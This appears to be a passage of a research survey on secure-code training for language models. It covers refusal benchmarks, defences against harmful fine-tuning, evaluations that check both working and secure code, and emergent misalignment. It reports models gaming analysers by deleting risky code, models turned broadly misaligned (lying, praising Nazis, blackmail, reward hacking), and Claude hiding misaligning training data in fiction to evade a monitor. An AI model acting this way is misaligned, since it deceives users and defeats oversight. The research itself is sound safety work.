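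An answer passes XSCode only if the model does not refuse and CodeGuru finds no flaw in its code. PurpCode had trained against CodeGuru, so its lead may come partly from writing code that CodeGuru accepts. The scores do not separate refusals from insecure answers, so they cannot show that PurpCode-32B refused less often than the other models.

### How well do researchers measure refusal?

Other tests of refusal have similar problems. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, none of which included a measure of how well independent annotators agreed on which answers were refusals.

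Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when nearly all answers are safe. Suppose two judges each mark 95% of answers as safe, but choose them at random. They will still agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which Young and Moody recommend, correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges actually agree on 95% of answers, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 95% suggests.

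One of the collections, MalwareBench, compared judging models with human experts on 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B about 69%. PurpCode-32B's results also rely on Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. MalwareBench used finer grades than PurpCode's rubric, and GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90% when the researchers merged four grades into two, so Llama may also be more reliable on yes-or-no questions. But several gaps between models in the PurpCode comparison are only one or two percentage points, and even a modest error rate in the judge could produce them.

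Scores from different collections are not comparable either. In RMCBench, models refused 40.4% of requests that described malicious code in words, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code for them to work on. The overall rate of 28.7% therefore depends on the mix of prompts. In CIRCLE, OpenAI's o4-mini refused only 7.1% of risky requests, although 99.6% of its responses to CyberSecEval's requests were safe. CIRCLE's requests are to run code that uses up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space, which is a very different kind of harm.

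Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished study, in which thirteen coding models refused almost all requests for harmful information in prose. The same models refused matching requests for working code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often. If this result holds up, a test that mixes the two kinds of request could make a coding model look much safer than it is.

The collections overlap heavily on familiar threats such as ransomware and spyware. They contain far fewer prompts about supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other programs depend on, or about attacks on firmware, the software built into devices. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses requests for supply-chain or firmware attacks.

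### Does refusal survive later training?

These tests examine a model as its developers left it. But many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which may be harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects refusal by fine-tuning five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The average share of requests the models answered across three collections of malicious-code prompts rose from 52% to 95%. In a test on one model, harmful examples from general topics weakened its refusal of malicious coding requests more than examples about cyberattacks did.

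After the harmful fine-tuning, the models could still recognise harmful requests, but this no longer led them to refuse. Tian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers that three of the models produced for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Even after the fine-tuning, a classifier using numbers from the later layers would rate a harmful request as more likely to be harmful than a harmless one more than 97% of the time.

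The researchers examined 32 requests for which one fine-tuned model had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, the model began to refuse but then produced harmful content. A test that checks only for an apology at the start of an answer would count all 22 as safe.

The team's defence, SafeHold, adds two losses to the customer's training. The company running the service chooses eight harmful requests in advance and writes one standard refusal. At every step, training reduces

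L = L_customer + 0.6 · L_anchor + L_refusal

L_customer is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the customer's examples. L_refusal is the same kind of loss, but on every token of the standard refusal to the eight requests. L_anchor keeps the model's first token close to what the original model would have chosen. For each of the eight requests, it is

Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

where v runs over all possible first tokens, and p and q are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to them. Suppose the original model would open with a refusal 90% of the time and comply 10% of the time, and the customer's data has shifted this to 30% and 70%. Treating each kind of opening as a single token, the loss is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03. It is zero when the two models agree.

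The table gives averages over the five models, in percent. LiSA was the strongest of the five earlier defences at preventing harmful answers:

| Model | Malicious requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests refused | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 4 | 42 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 95 | 59 | 38 |
| With LiSA | 47 | 11 | 35 |
| With SafeHold | 23 | 3 | 48 |

Both added losses were necessary. The model answered 72% of malicious requests with only the anchor and 43% with only the refusal loss. It answered 62% when the researchers kept the anchor but trained on just the first token of the refusal, which fits their finding that models can abandon a refusal partway through.

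With SafeHold, the models refused more malicious requests than they had before any harmful training, partly because the original models answered about half of them. The share answered with SafeHold ranged from 6% on one combination of model and test to 45% on another.

It is hard to see why models that had learned to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of harmless ones, or why training on harmful examples with SafeHold made models better at programming than they were originally. Tian and colleagues checked half of the judge's decisions on malicious requests by hand and agreed with all of them, so an unreliable judge is not an obvious explanation for the main result. Still, another team should repeat the experiment.

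SafeHold is also sensitive to its settings. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B answered 35% of malicious requests with the standard weight on the refusal loss, but 70% with half that weight and 59% with twice as much. The headline results use the weight that worked best on the same tests, so it may not suit a new model. The over-refusal test, XSTest, covers general topics, so it does not show whether the protected models would still help a penetration tester. SafeHold works only when the company controls the training, because anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it without the two extra losses.

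## Do the security gains survive tests that also require working code?

Suppose a model writes this function to save files that visitors upload to a website:

`def save_upload(folder, name, data): open(os.path.join(folder, name), "wb").write(data)`

A website has a path traversal flaw if a visitor can overwrite its settings by naming a file `../../app/settings.py`. Replacing `name` with `os.path.basename(name)` removes the flaw by dropping everything up to the last slash. Deleting the body of the function also removes the flaw, but the function then no longer works.

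| Version | Static analyser | Attack with a hostile name | Ordinary upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flaw found | Succeeds | Works |
| Repaired | Clean | Fails | Works |
| Body deleted | Clean | Fails | Does not work |

An empty function passes the analyser and withstands a real attack, and only an ordinary upload shows that it doesn't work. Suppose that, of a model's ten answers, three work but are insecure like the original code, four are repaired so that they are secure and still work, and three are empty. The model scores 70% for security and 70% for working code, but only the four repaired answers are useful to a careful developer because only they pass both tests.

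That 40% is the functional-and-secure rate, which counts refusals and blank answers as failures. It can't be calculated from separate scores for function and security. If 70% of answers work and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Most of the studies described so far also used different tasks for the two scores, measuring security on risky requests and usefulness on the short puzzles of HumanEval. A model that had learned to leave out file uploads would not lose points on HumanEval, because none of its puzzles require them.

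### SafeCoder on tasks with both kinds of test

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same program is both correct and secure. It has 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each request specifies the function's inputs and outputs in detail but does not mention security. One set of tests checks that the function does its job, and another attacks it and checks the result. For example, the tests set a time limit to catch programs that a hostile input can stall, and run C programs with a tool that reports memory errors. To show that each task is fair, the researchers wrote a secure solution that passes every test and an insecure one that fails only the security tests.

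They report the chance that at least one of k answers passes both sets. If a model writes n answers to a task and c of them pass, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one good answer in ten, the score is 10% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 5. The figures in this section use k = 1, because a developer who can't recognise a vulnerability also can't pick the good answer out of five.

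Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B before and after SafeCoder training. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the share that were secure hardly changed, going from 45% to 48%. In earlier tests by He and colleagues, who developed SafeCoder, the training lowered HumanEval scores by less than three points.

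The comparison is slightly unfair to SafeCoder. The untrained model had no instruction tuning, whereas SafeCoder trains on both security pairs and instruction data, so some of the damage could come from the instruction data or from a mismatch with the benchmark's prompts. A version of CodeLlama with ordinary instruction tuning would have been a better baseline.

### Deleted code that counted as secure

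In a larger re-evaluation, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) looked at what the broken programs contained. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, an earlier version of their *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model, CodeGuard+ restricts the model's output, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds nothing wrong. The researchers applied the methods to five open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, and PromSec also to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

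They used more than 2,300 Python tasks from two benchmarks, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT. BigCodeBench came with tests, and a language model wrote the tests for SecCodePLT. A program counted as secure only if all three analysers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) found no security problems.

On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the functional-and-secure rate. CodeGuard+ raised it on two models, but the researchers gave it the weaknesses that the analysers had found in the original model's answers. Security scores alone are misleading for PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bandit's score rose from 75.4% to 84.7% and Bearer's from 64.5% to 73.3%, but the share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the functional-and-secure rate fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

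One could object that the rate is too strict, since a program that fails one test out of six may need only a small correction. Dai and colleagues therefore also gave partial credit. A program with a reported vulnerability scores 0, and any other program scores

(eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1)

where p is the share of tests it passes. Passing half the tests earns 0.38 and passing all of them earns 1. PromSec still lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 0.44 to 0.38, so near misses do not explain the loss.

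The researchers then read the programs that had gone from working but insecure to "secure" but broken. The table covers DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on BigCodeBench:

| Method | Programs | Risky code removed | Nonsense or unrelated code | Flaw still there, but missed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
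| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In 143 of the 183 cases, the model had left out the risky part. In one, DeepSeek-Coder originally wrote a working program that created a set of files but had a path traversal flaw. With CodeGuard+, it wrote the import lines and the name of the function, then stopped. Some of the nonsense was the word "task" repeated.

The methods also broke programs that the models had originally written correctly and securely. SafeCoder broke 21% of these programs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 84% for Mistral-7B.

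These results are better evidence about lost functionality than about security, which is still measured by analysers. The second benchmark adds little because nearly every program fails its tests, so it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. Even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of the tasks.

### What does SafeCoder's 3.0% measure?

Tessa and colleagues found a much wider gap. They used the CodeLlama-7B version of SafeCoder that He and colleagues had released, and first repeated the original security test, where it scored 89.0%. They then gave it 67 unfinished Python programs from another benchmark, CodeSecEval, and collected ten completions of each. The percentages are shares of all 670 attempts:

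| Outcome | Share of attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| CodeQL found no flaw | 64.8 |
| Passed the tests for function and security | 3.0 |
| Ran but failed the tests | 33.4 |
| Did not run correctly | 37.0 |
| No program produced | 26.6 |

About 20 of the 670 attempts produced code that was both usable and secure, while CodeQL accepted more than 430. The low CodeQL score is mostly due to missing answers. CodeQL accepted 88% of the programs that SafeCoder did produce, almost the same as in the original test.

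SafeCoder was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers rewrote the comments in the unfinished programs as a student's questions, the model produced a program in only 45.7% of attempts, and 1.3% of attempts passed the tests.

However, the 3.0% is weak evidence that SafeCoder made the model worse, because the researchers did not run plain CodeLlama-7B on these tasks, and it might have done just as badly. Some of the tests also seem unreasonable. In one task, the prompt includes a comment with an instruction to load a login token using Python's `cPickle`, which can run hostile code hidden in the token. The test then supplies a JSON token instead. Code that follows the comment is insecure and fails, and code that avoids `cPickle` passes only if it happens to use JSON.

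The results also contain an error. The paper's stricter measure requires a program to pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests, yet SafeCoder scores 10.2% on it and 10.1% on the GPT-4o check alone. A program cannot pass all four checks more often than it passes one of them. Because the two figures are almost identical, the researchers may have left the tests out of the combined count by mistake.

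Like CWEval, both re-evaluations found that analysers greatly overrate these older methods. CWEval's before-and-after comparison is the better guide to the size of the problem, and it suggests that SafeCoder roughly halved CodeLlama-7B's useful output.

### PurpCode's comparison on one model

Liu and colleagues compared newer methods on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M. They applied SafeCoder, ProSec and the two stages of PurpCode to it separately. The figures are percentages, and higher is better:

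| Test | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode: rule learning | PurpCode: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure: CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Secure: CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Secure: university attackers (CodeGuru) | 47.9 | 67.9 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| Working and secure: CWEval, Python | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
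| Problems solved: HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Problems solved: MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| Legitimate security requests answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 97.9 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 93.4 | 96.8 |

The SafeCoder model and the finished PurpCode model both score about 98% on CodeLMSec, but these scores don't reflect a large difference in usefulness. The SafeCoder model refused most harmless requests, solved far fewer programming problems, and scored less than half as high as the original model on CWEval.

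SafeCoder's collapse may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues used it. In the original work, He and colleagues added their security pairs to the data that first taught a model to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues instead applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, which had already learned to follow instructions from much better data than SafeCoder's. A second round of this training could have overwritten some of what the model had learned. The result is a good reason not to apply SafeCoder to a finished assistant, but it doesn't show that the method fails in its original setting.

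PurpCode avoided this damage, and it answered more legitimate requests than the original model. Its effect on secure code is harder to judge, because the CodeLMSec score rose by 59 points and the CWEval score by 4.

Every CWEval score in the paper is a multiple of 4%, so the Python part probably had 25 tasks, each answered once, and a four-point difference is probably one task. The original model would then have solved 12 tasks, PurpCode 13, ProSec 14 and SafeCoder 5. A score near 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the test can detect SafeCoder's drop but cannot rank the other three models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 40% before PurpCode training and 48% after, which would be two more tasks.

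The CWEval results are therefore consistent with PurpCode having no effect, a small benefit or a moderate one on tasks like these, but they make a gain as large as the one on CodeLMSec very unlikely. SecPI's larger gain on CWEval shows that it is possible to make code more secure without breaking it.

### When one analyser selects, rewards and grades

Many of these scores are circular in the same way as SafeCoder's original results, because the analyser that guides the training also grades the final test. In PurpCode, CodeGuru checked the training data, supplied the reward, and graded two of the three analyser-based tests in the table.

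Suppose 40 out of 100 programs are vulnerable and an analyser flags only 20 of them. If training removes the flaws from exactly those 20 programs, the analyser's score rises from 80% to 100%, while the true share of secure programs rises from 60% to 80%. The score reflects the real gain of 20 points, but it still overstates the share of secure programs by 20 points. If training instead teaches the model to write the same 20 flaws in a form that the analyser doesn't recognise, the score still rises to 100%, but the true share stays at 60%.

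The second case requires very little change to the code. Peng and colleagues describe a CodeQL rule that looks for unsafe web address checks using Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. These checks matter when a site redirects visitors only to addresses it trusts. The researchers wrote two equally unsafe checks in slightly different ways, and CodeQL accepted both. It also flagged a safe check.

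CodeQL graded CodeLMSec and played no part in PurpCode's reward, yet PurpCode improved more on CodeLMSec than on the tests that CodeGuru graded. The model had evidently learned more than how to pass CodeGuru's checks. But both tools read code without running it, so their results don't show whether the improvement came from better programs or from programs that do less.

Two analysers can also miss the same vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues manually checked 42 of the programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN and found that 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL had caught 2 of these, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Two large language models flagged too many programs. One caught 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones, and the other flagged all 42.

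### How far can an analyser's verdict drift from the truth?

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, published in November 2026, directly measures the effect of circular grading. The researchers showed analyser warnings to three open models, either during or after code generation, without training them. They then graded the results with both the analysers and an independent check.

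RiskyPy is a set of 73 Python tasks that tend to trigger warnings. Testing four ways of passing on the warnings with three models gave 12 comparisons on these tasks. The share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and passed the independent security check rose significantly in only 2.

One of the four ways was to insert the warning as a comment in the unfinished code. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the share of working programs without warnings from 10.0% to 22.4%. The functional-and-secure rate fell from 52.5% to 45.7%, which could be due to chance. About half of the warnings on the models' original working programs were false alarms, so the models often rewrote code that was already safe.

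The independent check on RiskyPy was a language model. It agreed with each of two human experts on about 73% of programs, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Its verdicts are therefore noisy and could have missed some real improvements, but this noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 12 and 2.

A second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, uses security tests instead of a judge and targets weaknesses that leave few visible signs in the code. Between 62% and 87% of the models' working programs failed a security test. The analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. CodeQL and CodeGuru analyse programs more deeply and might do better, although CodeQL caught only a third of the vulnerable cases in the experiment with FALCON.

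The third benchmark, BaxBench, produced a real example like the empty upload function. Its tasks require web applications that accept connections from other machines. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, which is often a mistake elsewhere. The researchers told the models to ignore any advice that conflicted with the task, but the models followed Semgrep anyway in 79 of 83 cases, and the finished applications could not be reached.

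With warnings added to the prompt during writing, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that the benchmark's attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that was both functional and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Another method, which has the model repair its finished code using Bandit's report, stopped every attack, but only 2.4% of its applications worked.

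Training a model on an analyser's results might not have the same effect as showing it those results, because a reward can also include tests. The rewards in REAL and FALCON include tests, but PurpCode's reward for secure coding does not.

### Where the best models stand

A program that passes both functional and security tests may still be incorrect or insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* calls a program that passes CWEval's functional tests "functionally plausible" because it may still fail on untested inputs. Similarly, a program that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

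Frontier models have clearly improved on short tasks. In Peng and colleagues' January 2025 paper, GPT-4o had a functional-and-secure rate of 50.2%. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports 73–75% for closed frontier models in 2026. The test settings may differ, but the gain is too large for that alone to explain.

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2026, includes larger tasks. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks for an agent: filling in the function where the flaw was, rewriting the whole file, and rebuilding much of the project. In one project, a service mounted disks by running a system command, and an attacker could insert their own commands. The instructions describe what the service must do but not how to run the command safely.

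Some of the tests the researchers inherited searched the code for particular text, so an agent could pass by adding the right comment. Security experts rewrote these tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, the researchers pasted the correct repair into vulnerable programs as comments and required the tests to reject these programs.

The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Their code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate. Every agent therefore produced working but vulnerable code for at least 48% of the tasks. The best agent succeeded on all three versions of the same problem in only 12% of cases, and an agent that avoided a flaw in one version often introduced it in another. Taking more steps did not make the code more secure. The agents did worst when security depended on a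 policy that the instructions did not state.

The choice of tasks partly explains the gap between 75% and 25%. Wu and colleagues favoured public vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines and files in large projects, so 25.1% is not the rate for everyday programming. But the requests are ordinary, and a user who only checked that the software worked would have accepted most of the vulnerable programs.

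The benchmark compares finished agents from different companies, so it can't show how much any of the training methods contributed. To find out, researchers could train one model with and without a given method and run both versions on the same 450 tasks.

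## Can safety training data have effects its makers did not intend?

Training on insecure code can change how a model answers questions about unrelated subjects, such as medicine or history, and training on ordinary text can make a model's code less secure. Testing whether a model's programs work and are secure shows whether training improved them, but it does not detect changes in the model's answers on other subjects.

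### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on ordinary requests for Python code, paired with answers that each contained a vulnerability the user had not asked for and was not told about. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reprints an example in which a user asks how to copy a file. The code in the answer copies the file but also lets anyone who uses the computer change the copy.

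After this training, the models also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing like this. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

The standard test for this misalignment consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a language model judges the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o originally gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. According to Giordani, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

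Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Vulnerable code without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | The task, with a request for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose | The same vulnerable code | No |

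The insecure and educational datasets contain identical programs, so the code alone does not explain the effect. In the insecure dataset, the model harms a user who trusted it, while in the educational dataset it does what the user asked, for example to help a teacher prepare a class on security.

The educational data, which at first seemed harmless, can also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and then added a note to the eight questions, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes. With this note, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without it. For example, the model gave a sexist answer to a question about gender roles. Models trained on the secure dataset gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

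The GPT-4.1 result gives some support to PurpCode's rule against showing insecure code even as an example of what not to do.

### Imitating flawed code and learning to avoid it

Datasets for secure coding also contain vulnerable programs, but most methods do not train the model to write them. SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss makes the vulnerable tokens less likely, while ProSec and LPO use the vulnerable program as the rejected answer. Both approaches train the model to avoid vulnerable code, whereas Betley and colleagues trained models to write it.

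These methods therefore seem unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, but we found no test of either the unlikelihood loss or rejected answers for this effect.

The nearest evidence concerns refusals rather than code. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of harmful requests to which a model originally wrote two different refusals. After DPO training, it complied with those requests. This can happen because DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. Suppose a model gives the preferred refusal a probability of 0.5, the rejected refusal 0.4 and a harmful answer 0.1. If training changes the first two to 0.3 and 0.05, the loss falls, but the probability of the harmful answer rises to 0.65.

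Similarly, lowering the probability of a vulnerable program does not guarantee that the secure version becomes more likely. SafeCoder is less prone to this problem because its likelihood loss directly raises the probability of the secure version.

Some methods train a model towards vulnerable code. In their task-vector method, for example, Wang and colleagues train one copy of the model to prefer vulnerable programs, then subtract that copy's changes from the final model. The subtraction might also remove any broader misbehaviour the copy learned, but CodeQL and functional tests cannot show whether it does.

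A model can also imitate flaws that its developers did not mean to include in the training data. After GPT-4o had revised LPO's "secure" programs, analysers still found problems in 12.7% of them. Dubiński and colleagues found some misbehaviour in models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because analysers raise false alarms and report minor faults, whereas every answer in Betley and colleagues' data was insecure. Still, a developer could check for the effect with little effort by asking the finished model the same eight questions.

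### Does insecure code erode earlier training?

Giordani argues that the misbehaviour is older behaviour that returns when training on insecure code weakens the model's later training. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, it will continue almost any kind of text, including hostile text.

He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the instruction-tuned model, and an instruction-tuned model further trained on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to produce an answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure models gave this answer similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. After "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured words such as "help", while the other two also gave some probability to "control"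 and "erase".

Giordani then compared the models' activations as they processed insecure code. For each layer, he took the average difference between the instruction-tuned and base models' activations and treated it as the direction in which instruction tuning had moved the model. The insecure model stayed close to the instruction-tuned one in the early layers but moved back towards the base model in the deeper layers.

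To explain why the damage spreads beyond code, Giordani compared how instruction tuning had changed the model's processing of insecure code and of toxic conversations. One of the main directions of change was very similar in both cases. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to avoid both, weakening it for code could weaken it everywhere. Giordani also expects that strengthening one kind of good behaviour would strengthen the other. ProSec's results fit that prediction poorly, since its secure-coding training weakened refusals on one of two tests.

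Giordani's method may also partly explain another of his results. He compared the gradients (the weight changes computed from a training example) for insecure and educational examples, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. But he first subtracted an average from the gradients. If he averaged over both datasets together, this could make similar gradients look opposite. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, but subtracting their average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. In that case, the result would show that the two datasets differ, but not that they train the model in opposite directions.

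Erosion alone also does not easily explain some later findings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from the reasoning model o3-mini and from a version of it that had never had safety training. Both became misaligned, and the effect was stronger in the version without safety training, which had less to erode. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the training may activate a representation of bad behaviour that the model already has.

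This experiment is also relevant to automatic rewards, because it shows that a model can become misaligned without imitating anyone's bad answers. However, the experiment was designed to reward wrong answers consistently, while an analyser such as CodeGuru rewards insecure code only when it misses a flaw.

Soligo et al. (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They trained a model to behave badly only on the training task by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. But behaving badly in general gave a lower training loss and was more stable when they disturbed the model's internal numbers, so ordinary training tends to produce a model that behaves badly in general.

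Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspects that LoRA, a common shortcut in fine-tuning, contributes to this misalignment. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, and its "rank" controls how many. Cundy hypothesizes that a model with little room to learn many separate coding mistakes changes its general character instead. He tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. The simplest version of the hypothesis would predict a peak at the lowest rank, although a model with very few extra weights may be unable to learn much.

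These explanations can overlap. Becoming bad in general might be the easiest change for a model to learn because it only requires undoing some earlier training. Two other findings are more immediately useful to developers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found in twelve settings that the effect was weaker for prompts that the original model represented as less similar to the training data, so tests should include prompts that resemble that data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the misalignment.

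### Misbehaviour that returns in coding prompts

The obvious remedy is to add good examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations in different proportions, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the eight questions twice, first as they were and then with an instruction to put the answer in a template for a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

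| Model | Ordinary prompts, up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

With even a small proportion of harmless conversations in the training data, almost all of the misbehaviour disappeared from the ordinary test. The template brought back the same broad range of harmful advice, extreme views and lies, as well as bad code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It is another difficulty for a simple account of erosion, because a model that had completely lost its earlier training should misbehave without the template too.

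Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to questions with the template were misaligned, or about ten of the 2,400 the researchers collected. These came from two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards. Further safety training eliminated the misbehaviour on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

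Code models routinely receive Python templates as prompts, which are unusual for a general chatbot. A developer who tests a code model's general behaviour only with chat questions could therefore miss the misbehaviour that users are most likely to encounter. Writing general questions as comments, templates and unfinished files is a better test, but even this works only if the developer can guess which features of the training data matter.

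Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompt to make the bad behaviour seem expected. The hope is that the model will not repeat the behaviour without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as a malicious assistant. The model then gave misaligned answers under some innocent prompts, including an instruction to be direct and honest.

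The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning with the training answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. PurpCode's rule learning does both, since it trains the model on its own answers and safety analyses, but these experiments did not test secure-coding data.

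### Text that makes code less secure

A University of Illinois team tested the reverse effect in December 2025, in another survey titled *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B using two similarly sized datasets of public website comments, one benign and one toxic. Neither dataset contained code. They trained 17 versions of the models with different settings and had each attempt HumanEval's programming problems five times.

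The benign comments increased the number of vulnerabilities by 16%, and the toxic ones by 34%. The models still solved at least as many problems as before. The effect was larger in Llama, a general-purpose model, than in Qwen, which had specialised in code, and longer training made it worse.

These increases are relative, so if a model's programs originally had 50 vulnerabilities, the benign comments would raise the number to 58 and the toxic ones to 67. The researchers counted vulnerabilities with Bandit and Pylint. Pylint is mainly for finding programming errors and poor style, so some of the problems counted may not be security flaws, even though the team switched off several irrelevant warnings. HumanEval's short puzzles also give a model few chances to make a serious security mistake. The difference between the benign and toxic comments is more convincing than either total, because the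 researchers used the same tools for both.

An analyser could not have filtered out this data, because it contained no programs to scan. Removing toxic text would help, but by these figures almost half of the increase would remain. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that teaching a model to refuse could make its code less secure. A developer who adds conversations or refusals to a code model's training should therefore repeat the security tests afterwards, even if the model still solves as many programming problems.

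### Contaminated data and the limits of screening

Filtering training data can fail to remove unwanted traits even when nobody is trying to defeat the filter. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies unwanted traits that appeared in Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

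The other examples evidently carried the traits too, in a form the researchers could not identify. Many secure-coding methods depend on answers from a teacher model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Claude, and an analyser checks only the code in those answers. Comparing models trained on data from different teachers could reveal inherited habits that are not visible in any single example.

Deliberate contamination is harder to stop. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic. Researchers had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small test model and evade a monitor much like those that screen Anthropic's own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

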